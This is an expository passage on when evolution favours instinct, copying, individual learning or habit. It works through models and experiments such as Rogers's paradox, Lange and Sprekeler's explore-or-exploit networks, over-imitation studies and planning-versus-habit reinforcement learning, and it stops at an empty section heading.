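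Hinton and Nowlan then let genes leave some switches open. At the start, each switch has a 25 percent chance of being fixed correctly, a 25 percent chance of being fixed wrongly and a 50 percent chance of being open. During its life, an animal tries random settings of its open switches up to 1,000 times and stops if it finds the right combination. Its chance of becoming a parent is proportional to 1 + 19n/1000, where n is the number of trials left. An animal born with the combination is therefore 20 times as likely to become a parent as one that never finds it, and an animal that finds it halfway through life is about 10 times as likely.

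An animal with one switch fixed wrongly can never find the combination. With these settings, roughly one animal in 1,800 finds it in the first generation, compared with one in a million without learning. Those with more switches fixed correctly tend to find it sooner and leave more offspring. Learning therefore lets selection favour animals that have only part of the combination fixed. In the simulation, the wrong settings soon disappeared and the correct ones spread.

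But many switches were still open after 50 generations. An animal with three open switches has only eight combinations to try, so it finds the right one after about eight trials and loses less than 1 percent of its reproductive advantage. Selection therefore puts almost no pressure on the last few switches to become fixed. It may likewise leave the last part of a real behaviour to learning just because that part is quick to learn, even if it is the same for everyone.

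In *Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence*, Wang (2020) treats the simulation as a demonstration that evolution can select for faster learning. The animals do come to find the combination faster, but only because they have less left to learn. Their method, random guessing, never improves. The simulation also makes learning look especially useful by giving no credit for partial success. If each correct switch helped a little by itself, selection could make progress without learning.

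Conrad Waddington turned an environmentally triggered trait into an inborn one in fruit flies, though the trait was not a behaviour. *Genetic Assimilation of an Acquired Character* (1953) describes how he heated pupae to 40°C for a few hours. Some of them grew into adults that lacked a small vein in their wings. This is an example of plasticity, the capacity of one genotype to produce different traits in different conditions. Waddington bred from the flies that lacked the vein, heated their offspring and repeated the process. After about 14 generations, a few flies lacked the vein without any heating. He bred from these and obtained stocks in which the vein was usually missing at normal temperatures.

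Waddington called the process genetic assimilation. Ordinary selection can explain it without the flies inheriting any effect of the heat. The original flies differed genetically in how easily they could lose the vein during development. These differences didn't show at normal temperatures, because almost all the flies had the vein. The heat revealed them, and by breeding from the flies that lost the vein, he brought together genes that made it easier to lose. Eventually some flies had so many of these genes that they lost the vein without the heat.

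The missing vein didn't benefit the flies, and it spread only because Waddington bred from the flies that had it. The experiment therefore shows that selection can remove a trait's dependence on a trigger, but it doesn't show how often this happens in nature or whether it happens to learned behaviour.

Mery and Kawecki's experiment on flies comes closer to answering the second question. It found that learning sped up the evolution of an inborn preference or slowed it, depending on the fruit. Among the populations bred from eggs laid on pineapple, those that could learn evolved a stronger inborn preference for pineapple than those that could not. When the eggs came from orange instead, the inborn preference changed less in the populations that could learn.

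Both effects make sense, because learning can either hide genetic differences from selection or magnify them. If one fly is born to lay 60 percent of her eggs on orange and another 50 percent, but both learn to lay 90 percent there, selection favours neither. In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, learning magnifies differences, because having a few more switches right at birth can decide whether an animal succeeds at all. The original flies laid about 58 percent of their eggs on orange, so the populations bred from eggs laid on pineapple started further from the behaviour they needed. It would fit the simulation if learning helped most there. But two directions of selection are too few to establish a rule, and the flavours may have differed in other ways.

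### Choosing between a safe option and an unknown one

In all these cases an animal could learn what it needed within its lifetime. *Learning Not to Learn* (Lange and Sprekeler, 2020) models the case where there may not be enough time. An animal makes T choices in its life, each between the same two options. The first always gives a reward of 0. The second gives a reward whose mean, μ, is fixed within a life but varies between lives. This mean is drawn from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation s. The second, unknown option is therefore worse on average but better in some lives. A larger s makes it better more often and by a larger amount.

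In the simplest case there is no noise, so the unknown option pays exactly μ every time and a single trial reveals it. The trial costs 1 on average. Afterwards the animal has T − 1 choices left, and it keeps the unknown option if μ is above 0 and goes back to the safe one otherwise. Each remaining choice is then worth μ or 0, whichever is larger, so one trial is worthwhile if

(T − 1) × E[max(μ, 0)] > 1,

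where E stands for the average over all possible lives. For this distribution, E[max(μ, 0)] = s·φ(1/s) − Φ(−1/s), where φ is the height of the standard normal curve at a point and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of it.

| Standard deviation s | Lives in which the unknown option is better | Average gain from one trial if T = 100 | Shortest life in which a trial pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.42 | 237 choices |
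| 1 | 15.9% | 8.25 | 14 choices |
| 2 | 30.9% | 39.2 | 4 choices |

In a life of 100 choices, an animal should never try the unknown option if s is 0.5, because it would give up 1 for an average gain of 0.42. If s is 1, it should try, because the average gain is 8.25. Even when s is 0.5, trying is worthwhile in a life of 237 choices or more, because the animal has longer to benefit from a lucky find. In the 100-choice life with s at 0.5, an animal that follows the best policy never learns anything, and in about one life in 44 it misses a better option that a single trial would have revealed.

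So far, the model includes Stephens's first condition and the effect of lifetime. Adding noise introduces the second condition. Lange and Sprekeler let each reward vary around μ, so one trial is no longer enough to determine μ. After n trials, the animal's best estimate of μ is a weighted average of its starting assumption, −1, and the average reward it has received. If the noise has standard deviation v, the weight on experience is ns² / (ns² + v²).

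Suppose that s is 1, as in the favourable case above, and that v is 3. After nine trials the animal gives experience and its starting assumption equal weight. It loses 9 on average during those trials. Because its estimate is still so uncertain, it then gains only about 0.025 on each of the remaining 91 choices, or 2.3 in total. No other number of trials gives a net gain either. The unknown option is still better in almost one life in six, and in those lives choosing it 100 times would gain more than 50 on average. But the animal would lose too much in trials before it had good reason to believe the option was better.

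Lange and Sprekeler's second reason is that a behaviour may be fixed because learning a better one would take too long, even when the best action varies from one life to the next and knowing it would be valuable. For example, some bitter roots are harmless, while others damage the liver over 20 years. A woman who could tell them apart would eat better, but she could not find out by eating them and waiting, so she is better off with a dislike of bitterness that is sometimes wrong.

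### A sharp boundary

In the model, as learning becomes less worthwhile, the best amount of it drops to zero suddenly instead of gradually. With s = 1 and v = 3, an animal that makes 368 choices in its life should try the unknown option nine times, but one that makes 367 should never try it. One or two noisy trials would almost never change the animal's mind, so they would lower its payoff with almost no benefit.

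Lange and Sprekeler tested whether training artificial neural networks would produce the same boundary. They used recurrent networks, whose internal activity carries information from one choice to the next. At each step a network received its last action, the resulting reward and the time. Training adjusted the network's connections over thousands of simulated lives, which corresponds roughly to evolution. Within each life the connections stayed fixed, so the network could learn only through changes in its activity. Networks trained with large differences between lives and little noise came to explore and then settle on the better option. Networks trained with small differences and a lot of noise always took the safe option, even in lives where it was the worse one. The boundary between learning and fixed behaviour moved with the length of life, as the mathematics predicted.

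They then trained 1,000 networks close to the boundary, on the side where learning was slightly better. The networks differed only in their random starting points, but some explored by varying amounts and learned, while others never tried the unknown option. When trained further from the boundary, all 1,000 behaved in much the same way.

The example with nine trials shows why the networks split. In a life of 368 choices, trying nine times and never trying are worth almost the same, but trying three times loses about 1.5. A network that has stopped exploring does worse if it starts to explore a little, so training that works by small improvements can leave it stuck. Natural selection also works largely by small improvements, so a species might keep an instinct long after learning had become the better policy, and two similar species in similar places might differ because of their history.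 This is only an extrapolation from the networks, since a breeding population contains many variants at once and can sometimes cross such a gap. Researchers have since found a related trade-off in transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models.

Lange and Sprekeler also tried a richer problem, in which a network moved around a grid of 36 squares with three rewards on it. The smallest reward was always in the same place, the medium one could be in any of five places and the largest in any of 11. Networks trained for short lives walked straight to the small reward again and again. Those trained for longer lives searched for the medium reward, and those trained for still longer lives searched for the largest. The networks that explored also went back to the small reward near the end of a life, when they no longer had time to reach a better one. Networks did worse when their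 lives were much shorter or longer than the ones they had trained for. In this problem there were degrees of learning between instinct and full exploration, so the all-or-nothing split may be sharpest when there are only two options.

A two-option model leaves out much that matters to a human forager. A poisonous root can kill her, but a bad trial in the model does only minor harm. Her parents feed her while she makes mistakes, which makes exploring less risky. What she learns about one root may help her with the next, but the model's animal faces only one problem. The model also ignores the energy her brain needs whether or not she is learning, and the option of copying other people instead of relying on instinct or trying things herself.

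Another assumption in the model is that an animal can learn about an option only by trying it. But the woman who saw where wild pigs had been digging learned something about the roots before she tasted one. Suppose that reasoning like hers gave an animal as much information as nine trials, with only the loss from one. In a life of 100 choices with s = 1 and v = 3, where learning by trial alone was never worthwhile, the animal would gain about 2.5 and lose 1. Reasoning can therefore be worthwhile where the best action varies between lives but trial and error is too slow to find it.

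## Why copying others usually beats working things out

A forager doesn't have to taste unknown roots or reason about them if she can dig what her neighbours dig. Copying is quick and gives her the results of trials that other people made at their own risk. But her neighbours may be wrong, perhaps because they copied too. How well copying works therefore depends on how many people still find things out for themselves.

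### Rogers's paradox

The anthropologist Alan Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, worked out this dependence for an imaginary animal he called the snerdwump. Some snerdwumps learn individually. They always find the right behaviour, which adds b to their fitness, but finding it costs them c. The others copy a random member of the previous generation at no cost. Between generations the environment changes with probability u, and the old behaviour then stops working. (In Rogers's own version a wrong act does harm, and a disturbed environment may return to its earlier state. On average the two differences cancel out.)

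If everyone starts with a fitness of 1, an individual learner has 1 + b − c whatever the others do. A copier has 1 + qb, where q is the chance that the copied behaviour is right. Suppose that a share p of the population copies. With probability 1 − p, a copier has copied an individual learner, who was right. With probability p, she has copied another copier, who was right with probability q. In both cases the behaviour still works only if the environment has not changed since, so

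q = (1 − u)[(1 − p) + pq], which gives q = (1 − u)(1 − p) / [1 − (1 − u)p].

The table uses invented values, with c equal to half of b and a change once in ten generations on average (u = 0.1). An individual learner's fitness is then always 1 + 0.5b.

| Share who copy | Chance that a copier is right | Copier's fitness | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 90% | 1 + 0.90b | 1 + 0.50b |
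| 50% | 82% | 1 + 0.82b | 1 + 0.66b |
| 80% | 64% | 1 + 0.64b | 1 + 0.61b |
| 89% | 50% | 1 + 0.50b | 1 + 0.50b |
| Everyone | 0% | 1 | 1 |

Copiers multiply as long as they do better than individual learners, and they stop when q = 1 − c/b. Here that happens when 89 percent of the population copies. Everyone then has a fitness of 1 + 0.5b, the same as if nobody had ever copied, even though copying spread because it benefited the copiers. This result is known as Rogers's paradox.

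The gain disappears because each new copier leaves one fewer person checking what works now. The population would do best if about 60 percent copied, but selection keeps raising that share because copiers still do much better than individual learners.

People have used culture to settle in habitats where no other ape could live, so Rogers inferred that real culture must have some feature his model lacked. The snerdwumps in his model don't favour successful individuals or useful behaviours when they copy, never improve what they copy, and can't choose how to learn based on the information available. Later researchers have changed these assumptions one at a time, and *Revisiting Rogers’ Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (2025) applies the model to people who learn from AI systems.

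Aoki and Feldman (2014), in *Evolution of learning strategies in temporally and spatially variable environments*, review these models and find that whether the paradox arises depends on the model's details. In one model, knowledge goes out of date for a tenth of copiers each generation rather than for everyone at once. Suppose acting wrongly lowers survival by 60 percent and learning individually lowers it by 50 percent. People with outdated knowledge then often die before anyone can copy them, so a population of only copiers keeps an average survival of 90 percent, against 50 percent for individual learners. But if a change makes everyone's knowledge useless at once, copiers cannot do well without individual learners, and the paradox returns.

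### Copying first and reasoning when it fails

Real people can both copy and learn for themselves, rather than being born to do only one. *Critical social learning* (Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda, 2007) added a type called the critical learner, who copies first and keeps the behaviour if it works. If it doesn't, she finds a better one for herself.

If everyone learns this way, every adult ends up with the right behaviour, so the next generation always has good models to copy. Copying then fails only when the environment has just changed, so people lose c in fitness only in those generations. Average fitness is 1 + b − uc. With the values in the table, that is 1 + 0.95b, compared with 1 + 0.5b for a population of individual learners or for Rogers's mixture. The ability to find things out nearly doubles what people gain from behaving correctly, although they use it in only one generation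 in ten.

Reasoning doesn't have to be very reliable either. If it found the right answer only 70 percent of the time, about 96 percent of critical learners would still end up with the right behaviour in the version of the model that Aoki and Feldman set out. When critical learners reason badly, their children try the wrong behaviour, see it fail and reason again, whereas right answers are copied until the environment next changes. Critical learners would have a fitness of 1 + 0.89b, compared with only 1 + 0.2b for individual learners. Enquist and colleagues likewise found that the success of their strategy hardly depends on how often individual learning works. The strategy loses its advantage when copying is very inaccurate, when the environment is highly variable or when copying carries a much larger fitness penalty than individual learning.

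The calculation so far leaves out k, the fitness a person loses by having the ability to reason, whether or not she uses it. Among critical learners, a person who could only copy would have the right behaviour 90 percent of the time and would not lose k. The ability to reason would add only u(b − c), or 0.05b, to her fitness. If k is larger than that, selection favours people without the ability. If k is 0.1b, they would spread until they made up 56 percent of the population, and everyone's fitness would be 1 + 0.8b. That is lower than if everyone had the ability, but the gain is still twice that of a population of individual learners, who would also lose k.

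Selection is less likely to remove reasoning in this way if copying and reasoning need much of the same brain tissue, because losing reasoning would then save little. *Rogers’ paradox*, a short account of these models, says that both kinds of learning probably rely on the same mechanisms, such as learning by association. Shared mechanisms would also help to explain why primate species that copy more tend to invent more, although copying may itself have favoured larger brains.

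### When failure is hard to see

A critical learner has to know whether the behaviour she copied is working. Aoki and Feldman point out that the model assumes she knows. That is reasonable when a fish trap catches no fish, but not when a root damages the liver over 20 years.

To see how much the assumption matters, suppose that a person whose copied behaviour is wrong notices with probability d, and that she never rejects a behaviour that works. If everyone learns this way, the share of adults with the right behaviour settles at

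d / [1 − (1 − u)(1 − d)].

With u = 0.1, 91 percent of people are still right when they notice only half of all failures, and average fitness falls only from 1 + 0.95b to 1 + 0.86b. The next generation can catch an error that one generation misses, so detection can be poor as long as changes are rare. The advantage over individual learning disappears only when people notice as few as about one failure in ten.

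The opposite mistake is to reject a behaviour that works. If she does this a fifth of the time but notices every failure, she has to reason more often, and her fitness falls to 1 + 0.86b, the same as when she misses half the failures. This assumes her reasoning leads her back to the right behaviour, but it may not. Suppose soaking the root for a day removes a slow poison. A woman who skips the soaking saves work and notices no difference at dinner. If she judges by what she can see, she will replace a safe recipe with a dangerous one, and her daughters may copy it.

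People can therefore copy critically where results are quick and clear, but they may do better to copy everything where results are slow or hard to interpret. *The form of uncertainty affects selection for social learning* calls this difficulty payoff ambiguity and treats it as separate from change in the environment. It can persist even in a stable environment, where the soaking may have been right for a thousand years without anyone being able to say why.

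### Instinct, copying and finding out for oneself

If the environment stays the same for long enough, selection can make the right behaviour inborn, so even copying becomes unnecessary. Kenichi Aoki and Marcus Feldman describe simulations they ran with Joe Yuichiro Wakano to compare individual learning, copying and inborn behaviour. Individual learning did best when the environment changed at short intervals, copying when it changed at intermediate ones and inborn behaviour when it changed at long ones. After a recent change, the previous generation's solution is often wrong. With more time between changes, parents usually have the right solution, but selection has not had time to make it inborn.

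How long an interval has to be depends on how quickly instincts can evolve. In a model by Wakano and Aoki, a small share ρ of the population already carries gene variants that will produce the right instinct after the next change. Learning can spread among animals that act purely on instinct if

(1 − ρ)(1 − s)^(l−1)(s − c) > ρc,

where l is the number of generations between changes, and s and c are the losses in fitness from acting wrongly and from learning individually. (This rearranges the condition that Aoki and Feldman give.) Suppose that acting wrongly halves an animal's fitness, individual learning lowers it by 10 percent and 1 percent of animals carry the variants in advance. Learning can then spread if the environment changes at least every nine generations. With ten generations between changes, selection produces the new instinct soon enough to keep learning out.

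Wakano and Aoki also found that a little copying could not spread on its own among animals that all act on instinct, because none of them has discovered anything worth copying. Some individual learning has to evolve before copying or together with it. The ability to find things out therefore matters more than its rare use would suggest, although the model doesn't distinguish reasoning from trial and error.

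A person's knowledge can become useless when she moves or when the place she lives in changes, but copying others helps more after a move. A forager who crosses a ridge can copy the people who live there, whereas if a drought changes her own valley, her neighbours' knowledge is out of date too. Deffner, Kleinow and McElreath (2020), in *Dynamic social learning in temporally and spatially variable environments*, tested this in an experiment with 237 participants, some of whom migrated between groups. As the theory predicts, people copied more after moving than after the best choice changed where they already were. They also tended to follow the majority, and after both kinds of change they favoured more experienced people.

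### A tournament of copiers

The equations cover only a few simple strategies. To compare many more, Rendell, Boyd and colleagues held a computer tournament, which they described in *Why Copy Others?* (2010). They offered a first prize of €10,000 and received 104 entries, mostly from academics.

Each entry was a set of rules for simulated animals that could perform 100 behaviours. Most behaviours had low payoffs and a few had high ones, and any payoff could change between rounds. An animal made one of three moves each round. It could Innovate, which meant learning the exact payoff of a random behaviour it didn't yet know. It could Observe, which meant seeing a behaviour another animal was performing and getting a rough idea of its payoff. Or it could Exploit, which meant performing a behaviour it knew and collecting the payoff. Each animal had a 1 in 50 chance of dying each round, and animals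 with higher average payoffs over their lives were more likely to produce the replacements. An entry's score was its average share of the population late in the simulation.

The entries first competed in pairs, and the ten best then competed together under many conditions. The winner, discountmachine, hardly ever used Innovate. When Rendell and colleagues rewrote it to learn only through Innovate, it came last among the finalists. In direct contests between the two versions, the Innovate-only version established itself only when each payoff had a 50 percent chance of changing every round.

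This surprised the organisers, because copying had no built-in advantage. It took one move, the same as innovating, and was less accurate. In the first stage, 53 percent of Observe moves taught the animal nothing new, mostly because it already knew the behaviour it saw. Copying won because animals usually performed the best behaviour they knew, so copiers saw behaviours that others had already selected. If a random new behaviour is worth 1 on average, and payoffs follow the exponential distribution that the tournament used, the better of two behaviours is worth 1.5 on average and the best of five about 2.3. Copying did badly in simulations where copiers could not benefit from this selection.

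The best entries also spent little time learning of any kind. They mostly repeated what they knew and learned in short bursts when payoffs dropped, which is close to how a critical learner behaves. The winner also gave older information less weight. For example, if it recorded a payoff of 10 twenty rounds ago, the average payoff is 2 and each payoff has a 5 percent chance of changing per round, then the chance that nothing has changed is 0.95²⁰, or 36 percent. Its estimate of the current payoff is therefore 0.36 × 10 + 0.64 × 2, or about 4.9. It used similar estimates to decide whether learning was worth a round, so the most successful copier still did a good deal of calculation about when to learn and how much to rely on old information.

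Part of Rogers's paradox also reappeared. Entries that won in competition tended to have low average payoffs when they made up the whole population, because there were no innovators to copy. Three of the top four relied entirely on copying. Alone, they could keep their payoffs up only because copying errors sometimes produced new behaviours. In mixed populations they did well by copying others' discoveries.

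The tournament's main limitation as a comparison with reasoning is that Innovate returns a random behaviour, whereas a person who reasons can rule out most bad options before trying anything. An innovator who could choose the most promising of five untried behaviours would do as well as someone copying an animal that knew five. The tournament shows that copying beats blind trial and error over a wide range of conditions, but it doesn't test it against deliberation.

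The animals also couldn't improve a behaviour. *The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution* (Eriksson, Miu and colleagues, 2024) reports a second tournament, in which entries chose between learning new behaviours and refining those they had. Refined behaviours brought higher payoffs as the population converged on a few successful ones, and these conditions favoured blind copying. That makes sense, because a behaviour improved over many generations is harder for one individual to find alone.

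### Children who copy too much

Human children copy more faithfully than the task requires. Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten (2005) showed this with a puzzle box that held a reward. Young chimpanzees at an African sanctuary and three- and four-year-old children watched an adult push a stick into a hole in the top of the box and then into a second hole at the front. Only the second action could reach the reward. When the box was opaque, both chimpanzees and children copied both actions. When it was transparent, they could see that the stick in the top hole touched nothing useful. The chimpanzees then mostly skipped that step, but the children kept copying it.

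Psychologists call the copying of unnecessary actions over-imitation. Derek Lyons, Andrew Young and Frank Keil (2007) tested whether children do it to please the adult. They first trained three- to five-year-olds to point out unnecessary actions and praised them for doing so. The children then watched an adult open new objects with some unnecessary steps. They still copied these steps when they thought the test was over, when they were in a hurry and even after an experimenter told them to leave out anything silly. They copied much less when the unnecessary step involved a part that was not physically connected to the rest of the object.

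Lyons and colleagues concluded that children automatically assume that an adult's deliberate actions cause the result. Children didn't copy actions on unconnected parts, which supports this conclusion, because a wish to please would have led them to copy those actions too. But the experiments don't rule out every social motive. Children may think that the extra step is the proper way to open the box, as saying grace is the proper way to begin a meal, and they may follow such a rule even when nobody is watching. Horner and Whiten suggested that children might be more sensitive than chimpanzees to cultural conventions.

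Over-imitation wastes a few seconds on a puzzle box, but it could save a child's life when preparing the root that needs soaking. A child usually can't tell the two cases apart, and skipping a necessary step can do far more harm than copying a useless one, so copying everything is a good policy even if most of the extra steps are useless. This assumes that the adult has reasons for what she does, or at least inherited the steps from people whose children survived. The policy depends on deliberate steps usually being useful, which isn't true when an experimenter adds pointless ones on purpose.

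### Improving a wheel without understanding it

If each generation copies what worked and sometimes improves it, people could end up with technology that none of them understands. Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi (2019) tested this with a wheel that rolled down a sloping track and had four spokes, each with a weight that could slide in or out. Each participant had five attempts to make the wheel roll as fast as possible. Participants worked in chains of five, and everyone after the first saw the settings and speeds of the previous person's last two attempts.

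Over the five generations, the average speed rose from roughly 124 to 146 metres an hour, close to the fastest the wheel could go. Participants were also tested on predicting which of two wheels would be faster, and their scores hardly changed. In other chains, people could write down a theory for their successor, but this improved neither the wheels nor the predictions. The wheel's speed depends on how close the weights are to the centre and where its centre of mass is when it starts. Most people noticed only one of these factors, and their theories led successors to overlook the other.

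François Osiurak and colleagues (2021) partially repeated the experiment but found that understanding of the wheel increased over the generations along with its speed. They argue that people use technical reasoning (reasoning about how physical objects act on one another) when they learn from a design and improve it. Their finding makes the original study's flat understanding scores weaker evidence that understanding plays no part. But it doesn't show that better understanding caused the higher speeds, since people could also learn how the wheel works from seeing faster versions of it.

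The original result is also compatible with a good deal of reasoning. Each chain had only 25 attempts at a problem with thousands of possible settings, so people probably didn't move the weights blindly. Someone who thinks "the last change helped, so I'll move that weight a little further" is reasoning about consequences, even if she has no correct theory of wheels. The task also gave participants an exact speed after every attempt, so they could easily recognise an improvement. Critical learning depends on this kind of clear feedback, which slow poisons don't provide.

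The wheel does show that a group can get more out of partial reasoning than any member could alone. Each person needs only enough insight to make an occasional improvement, and copying preserves it for the next person. An ability that produces poor theories can therefore still be worth having, just as reasoning with a 70 percent success rate was enough for critical learners.

### Adults who copy too little

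In many experiments, adults don't copy whenever they can, which is surprising given the results of the tournament and the puzzle boxes. *'Cultural Evolution in the Digital Age' Book Club* contrasts the evidence that children copy blindly with the view that people are wary of influence, and suggests that the two camps may partly be emphasising different things.

Alex Mesoudi (2011) had people design a virtual arrowhead by choosing its shape, size and other features. They tested each design in a simulated hunt and could either change it themselves or copy somebody else's. Because the features interacted, a design could be better than all similar designs and still be far from the best possible. Small changes to such a design only made it worse, but copying a more successful hunter could lead to a better one. People who more often copied the most successful member of their group got better results,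 though most people would have done better by copying more. The advantage came mainly from a minority who copied the best hunter on more than half of their opportunities.

The heavy copiers did better than the others, but they were also better than average at improving designs on their own, so their success did not come from copying alone. Mesoudi suggested that the others might be producing information that the copiers used, as in Rogers's mixture. The copiers' advantage does not fit a balanced mixture, however, because both types do equally well in one.

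Olivier Morin and colleagues (2021) reviewed studies of five kinds of experimental task, including tasks in which people revise an estimate after seeing someone else's. People gave social information too little weight in 45 studies and too much in only four. This pattern is too consistent to come from one badly designed task, and Morin and colleagues found that no single explanation accounts for all of it.

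Under-using other people's information may harm people less than the number of studies on it suggests. Suppose two equally good judges estimate the weight of a pig and make independent errors. If one of them averages the two estimates, she halves her expected squared error. If she moves only 30 percent of the way towards the other estimate, she still gets 84 percent of that benefit. Moderate stubbornness is a small mistake in this kind of task. It was a larger mistake in the arrowhead task, where a person could stay stuck with a poor design.

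People may also bring habits into the laboratory from places where copying is less reliable. *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies* presents a model in which individuals learn from rewards how much to trust different signs that someone is worth copying. In more variable environments, they learn to give less weight to what others do and more to the payoffs others get. A participant who has often received bad advice from strangers could sensibly discount a stranger's answer in an experiment, even if it is as good as her own. This explanation would fit Mesoudi's finding that people copied the best hunter slightly more as the experiment went on.

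These experiments don't show that adults reason more than they need to in daily life. The participants had come to solve a problem, the experimenter had made sure it was new to them, and they had little else to do. Many also relied on trial and error instead of working out an answer. Outside the laboratory, a person who ignores her neighbour's advice about where to dig for roots usually falls back on habit and returns to the bank where she has always dug.

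## How control passes from planning to habit

A forager who returns to the riverbank where she has always dug for tubers may have compared it with other places and judged it the best, or she may just be doing what she did yesterday. An observer can't tell which until something changes. Once she knows that a flood has washed the tubers away, she will go somewhere else if she is planning, but still return to the empty bank if she is acting on habit.

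Many habits begin as actions that people had to think about. Two mathematical models explain when an animal should stop thinking about such actions and rely on habit. Both treat planning and habit as different ways of estimating how much an action is worth.

### Predicted outcomes and stored values

The two ways come from reinforcement learning, the study of how animals and computer programs can learn from rewards which actions to take. In model-based control, which is a form of deliberation, the forager uses her knowledge of the world (her model) to predict where each action would lead, what she could do next and what she would have at the end. In model-free control, she stores a value for each action in each situation, based on how much reward it has brought in the past, and tends to choose the action with the highest value. The stored value doesn't include what the reward was or how the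 action produced it.

She updates a stored value only by acting and seeing what she gets:

new value = old value + α × (reward − old value),

where α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. If the reward comes only after several actions, the value stored for the next situation stands in for the reward still to come.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the riverbank has a stored value of 10 and that α is 0.1. If the forager predicts outcomes, the bank is worth nothing to her as soon as a neighbour tells her about the flood. But its stored value is still 10. It falls to 9 after her first wasted trip and drops below 5 only after her seventh. The advantage of a stored value is that she can look it up almost instantly, whereas planning can take minutes.

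### Rats that keep pressing the lever

Psychologists tell the two kinds of control apart with a devaluation test, which Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson developed for rats. A hungry rat first learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenter then makes the pellets unattractive, either by letting the rat eat its fill of them or by pairing them with a drug that causes nausea. When the rat can next press the lever, no pellets come out, so it can't learn by pressing that the lever now leads to something unattractive. A rat that predicts the outcome should press less than before, while one that relies on a stored value should keep pressing, because nothing has happened at the lever to lower that value.

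In Adams (1982), rats that had earned 100 pellets before the devaluation pressed less afterwards. For rats that had earned 500, pressing had become a habit through practice, and they pressed about as much as rats whose pellets were still good.

The knowledge behind an action seems to survive after the action becomes a habit. *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) reviews experiments in which researchers damaged different parts of rats' brains. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, learned to press a lever for food fairly normally but never formed the habit, however long they trained. After damage to one part of the prefrontal cortex, even briefly trained rats acted out of habit and kept pressing for food they no longer wanted. When researchers disabled a neighbouring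 part in overtrained rats, the rats went back to pressing less when they no longer wanted the food. They must still have known what the lever produced, although they had stopped using that knowledge.

Long practice doesn't always produce a habit. Rats that could press a lever for one food or pull a chain for another still worked less for a food once it was devalued, even after extensive training. There is weaker evidence that rats also keep planning the last step before a reward, such as putting their nose into the food tray.

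### Relying on the more certain estimate

Daw and colleagues propose that the brain estimates an action's value through both model-based planning and model-free habit learning, and uses whichever estimate is more certain. At first, the model-based estimate is better because it uses experience more efficiently. A rat that discovers food in the tray can immediately infer that anything leading to the tray is worth doing. Under model-free control, the value of earlier actions rises only gradually, as the rat repeats the sequence.

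After long practice, the stored value becomes accurate. Planning still introduces errors, because an animal cannot examine every possibility and each further step adds uncertainty. Daw and colleagues model these errors as noise that practice does not remove. The stored value therefore eventually becomes more certain than the estimate from planning, and the animal acts on habit.

This also explains the exceptions. Evaluating the last step before the reward requires little planning, so little noise builds up. When there are two actions and two foods, the rat has less experience of each, so its stored values remain uncertain for longer. Daw and colleagues reproduced both exceptions and the effect of overtraining in simulations. On this account, the animal uses habit when habit is likely to give the better answer.

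The proposal has a weakness as an explanation of why people seldom reason. In the model, both systems calculate their estimates every time before the two are compared, so the animal saves no time by acting on habit. Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, point out that real animals get faster. A rat in an unfamiliar maze pauses at a junction and looks down one arm and then the other, but it does this much less often after extensive practice.

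### When planning is worth the time

Keramati and colleagues propose that an animal decides whether to plan before it starts. It should plan only if

expected improvement from planning > average reward rate × planning time.

The right-hand side is what the animal could have gained by acting instead of planning. If a forager collects 2 units of food a minute and planning takes half a minute, planning must improve her expected result by more than 1 unit to be worthwhile.

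Planning can improve the result only if it changes what she does. Suppose she expects 10 units from a visit to the riverbank and 8 from a visit to the hill, so that without further thought she would go to the river. Finding out what the hill is really worth helps her only if the answer is more than 10. If her uncertainty about the hill follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the river looks better by d, the expected improvement is

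σ·φ(d/σ) − d·Φ(−d/σ),

where φ and Φ have the same meanings as in the choice between a safe option and an unknown one. Here d is 2. Suppose also that yields vary from visit to visit with a standard deviation of 10, so that after n visits her uncertainty is about 10/√n.

| Visits to each place | Uncertainty σ | Expected improvement from planning | Is half a minute of planning worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|
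| 4 | 5 | 1.15 | Yes |
| 25 | 2 | 0.17 | No |
| 100 | 1 | 0.01 | No |

She should stop planning after about five visits, because by then she is confident enough in the ranking that more thought is unlikely to change it. If she had less to do and collected only 0.2 units a minute, half a minute of planning would have to gain only 0.1 units to be worthwhile, and she should go on planning until about her 35th visit. Busy people should therefore form habits sooner than idle ones, even when both plan equally well.

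The rule also explains why choices between equally good options can stay deliberate. In the model, old experiences gradually drop out of the stored values, so some uncertainty always remains. Suppose it never falls below σ = 3. When the river looks better by 2 units, planning then gains 0.45 and isn't worthwhile. When the two places look equally good, it gains 1.2 and remains worthwhile however often she has visited them. This matches the behavior of the rats with two equally attractive foods. When one food is much better than the other, Keramati and colleagues' rule predicts a habit after long training, whereas Daw and colleagues' model predicts continued planning. Nobody had run that experiment when Keramati and colleagues wrote.

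In simulations of the devaluation test, an animal given 40 training trials was still planning, and it changed its behaviour as soon as the food lost its value. With 240 training trials, it stopped planning after almost 100, and devaluation had no immediate effect. As unrewarded presses lowered its average reward, time became less valuable and the estimated values of its two actions moved closer together. Eventually planning became worthwhile again, and the animal stopped pressing.

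An animal that had to plan in order to decide whether to plan would save nothing by relying on habit. Keramati and colleagues avoid this problem by using only the stored values to calculate the expected improvement from planning. Their formula relies on the strong assumption that planning always reveals an action's true value. In a completely unfamiliar task, the stored values are very uncertain, so the animal should plan under this rule, but it may not yet know enough to do so. Keramati and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that animals can learn much about a new place by looking around, and people can learn by being told.

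The rule also fails when a quick answer feels more certain than it should. Gordon Pennycook and David Rand discuss an example in a commentary on Burkart and colleagues. A bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people, including about 65 percent of undergraduates in one study, say the ball costs 10 cents, but the answer is 5 cents. Nearly all of them could do the arithmetic, but they don't check because they see no reason to doubt their first answer. Pennycook and Rand argue that the ability to decide when to think is a separate part of human intelligence, which researchers overlook when they measure only how well people think.

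### Five failed attempts to create habits

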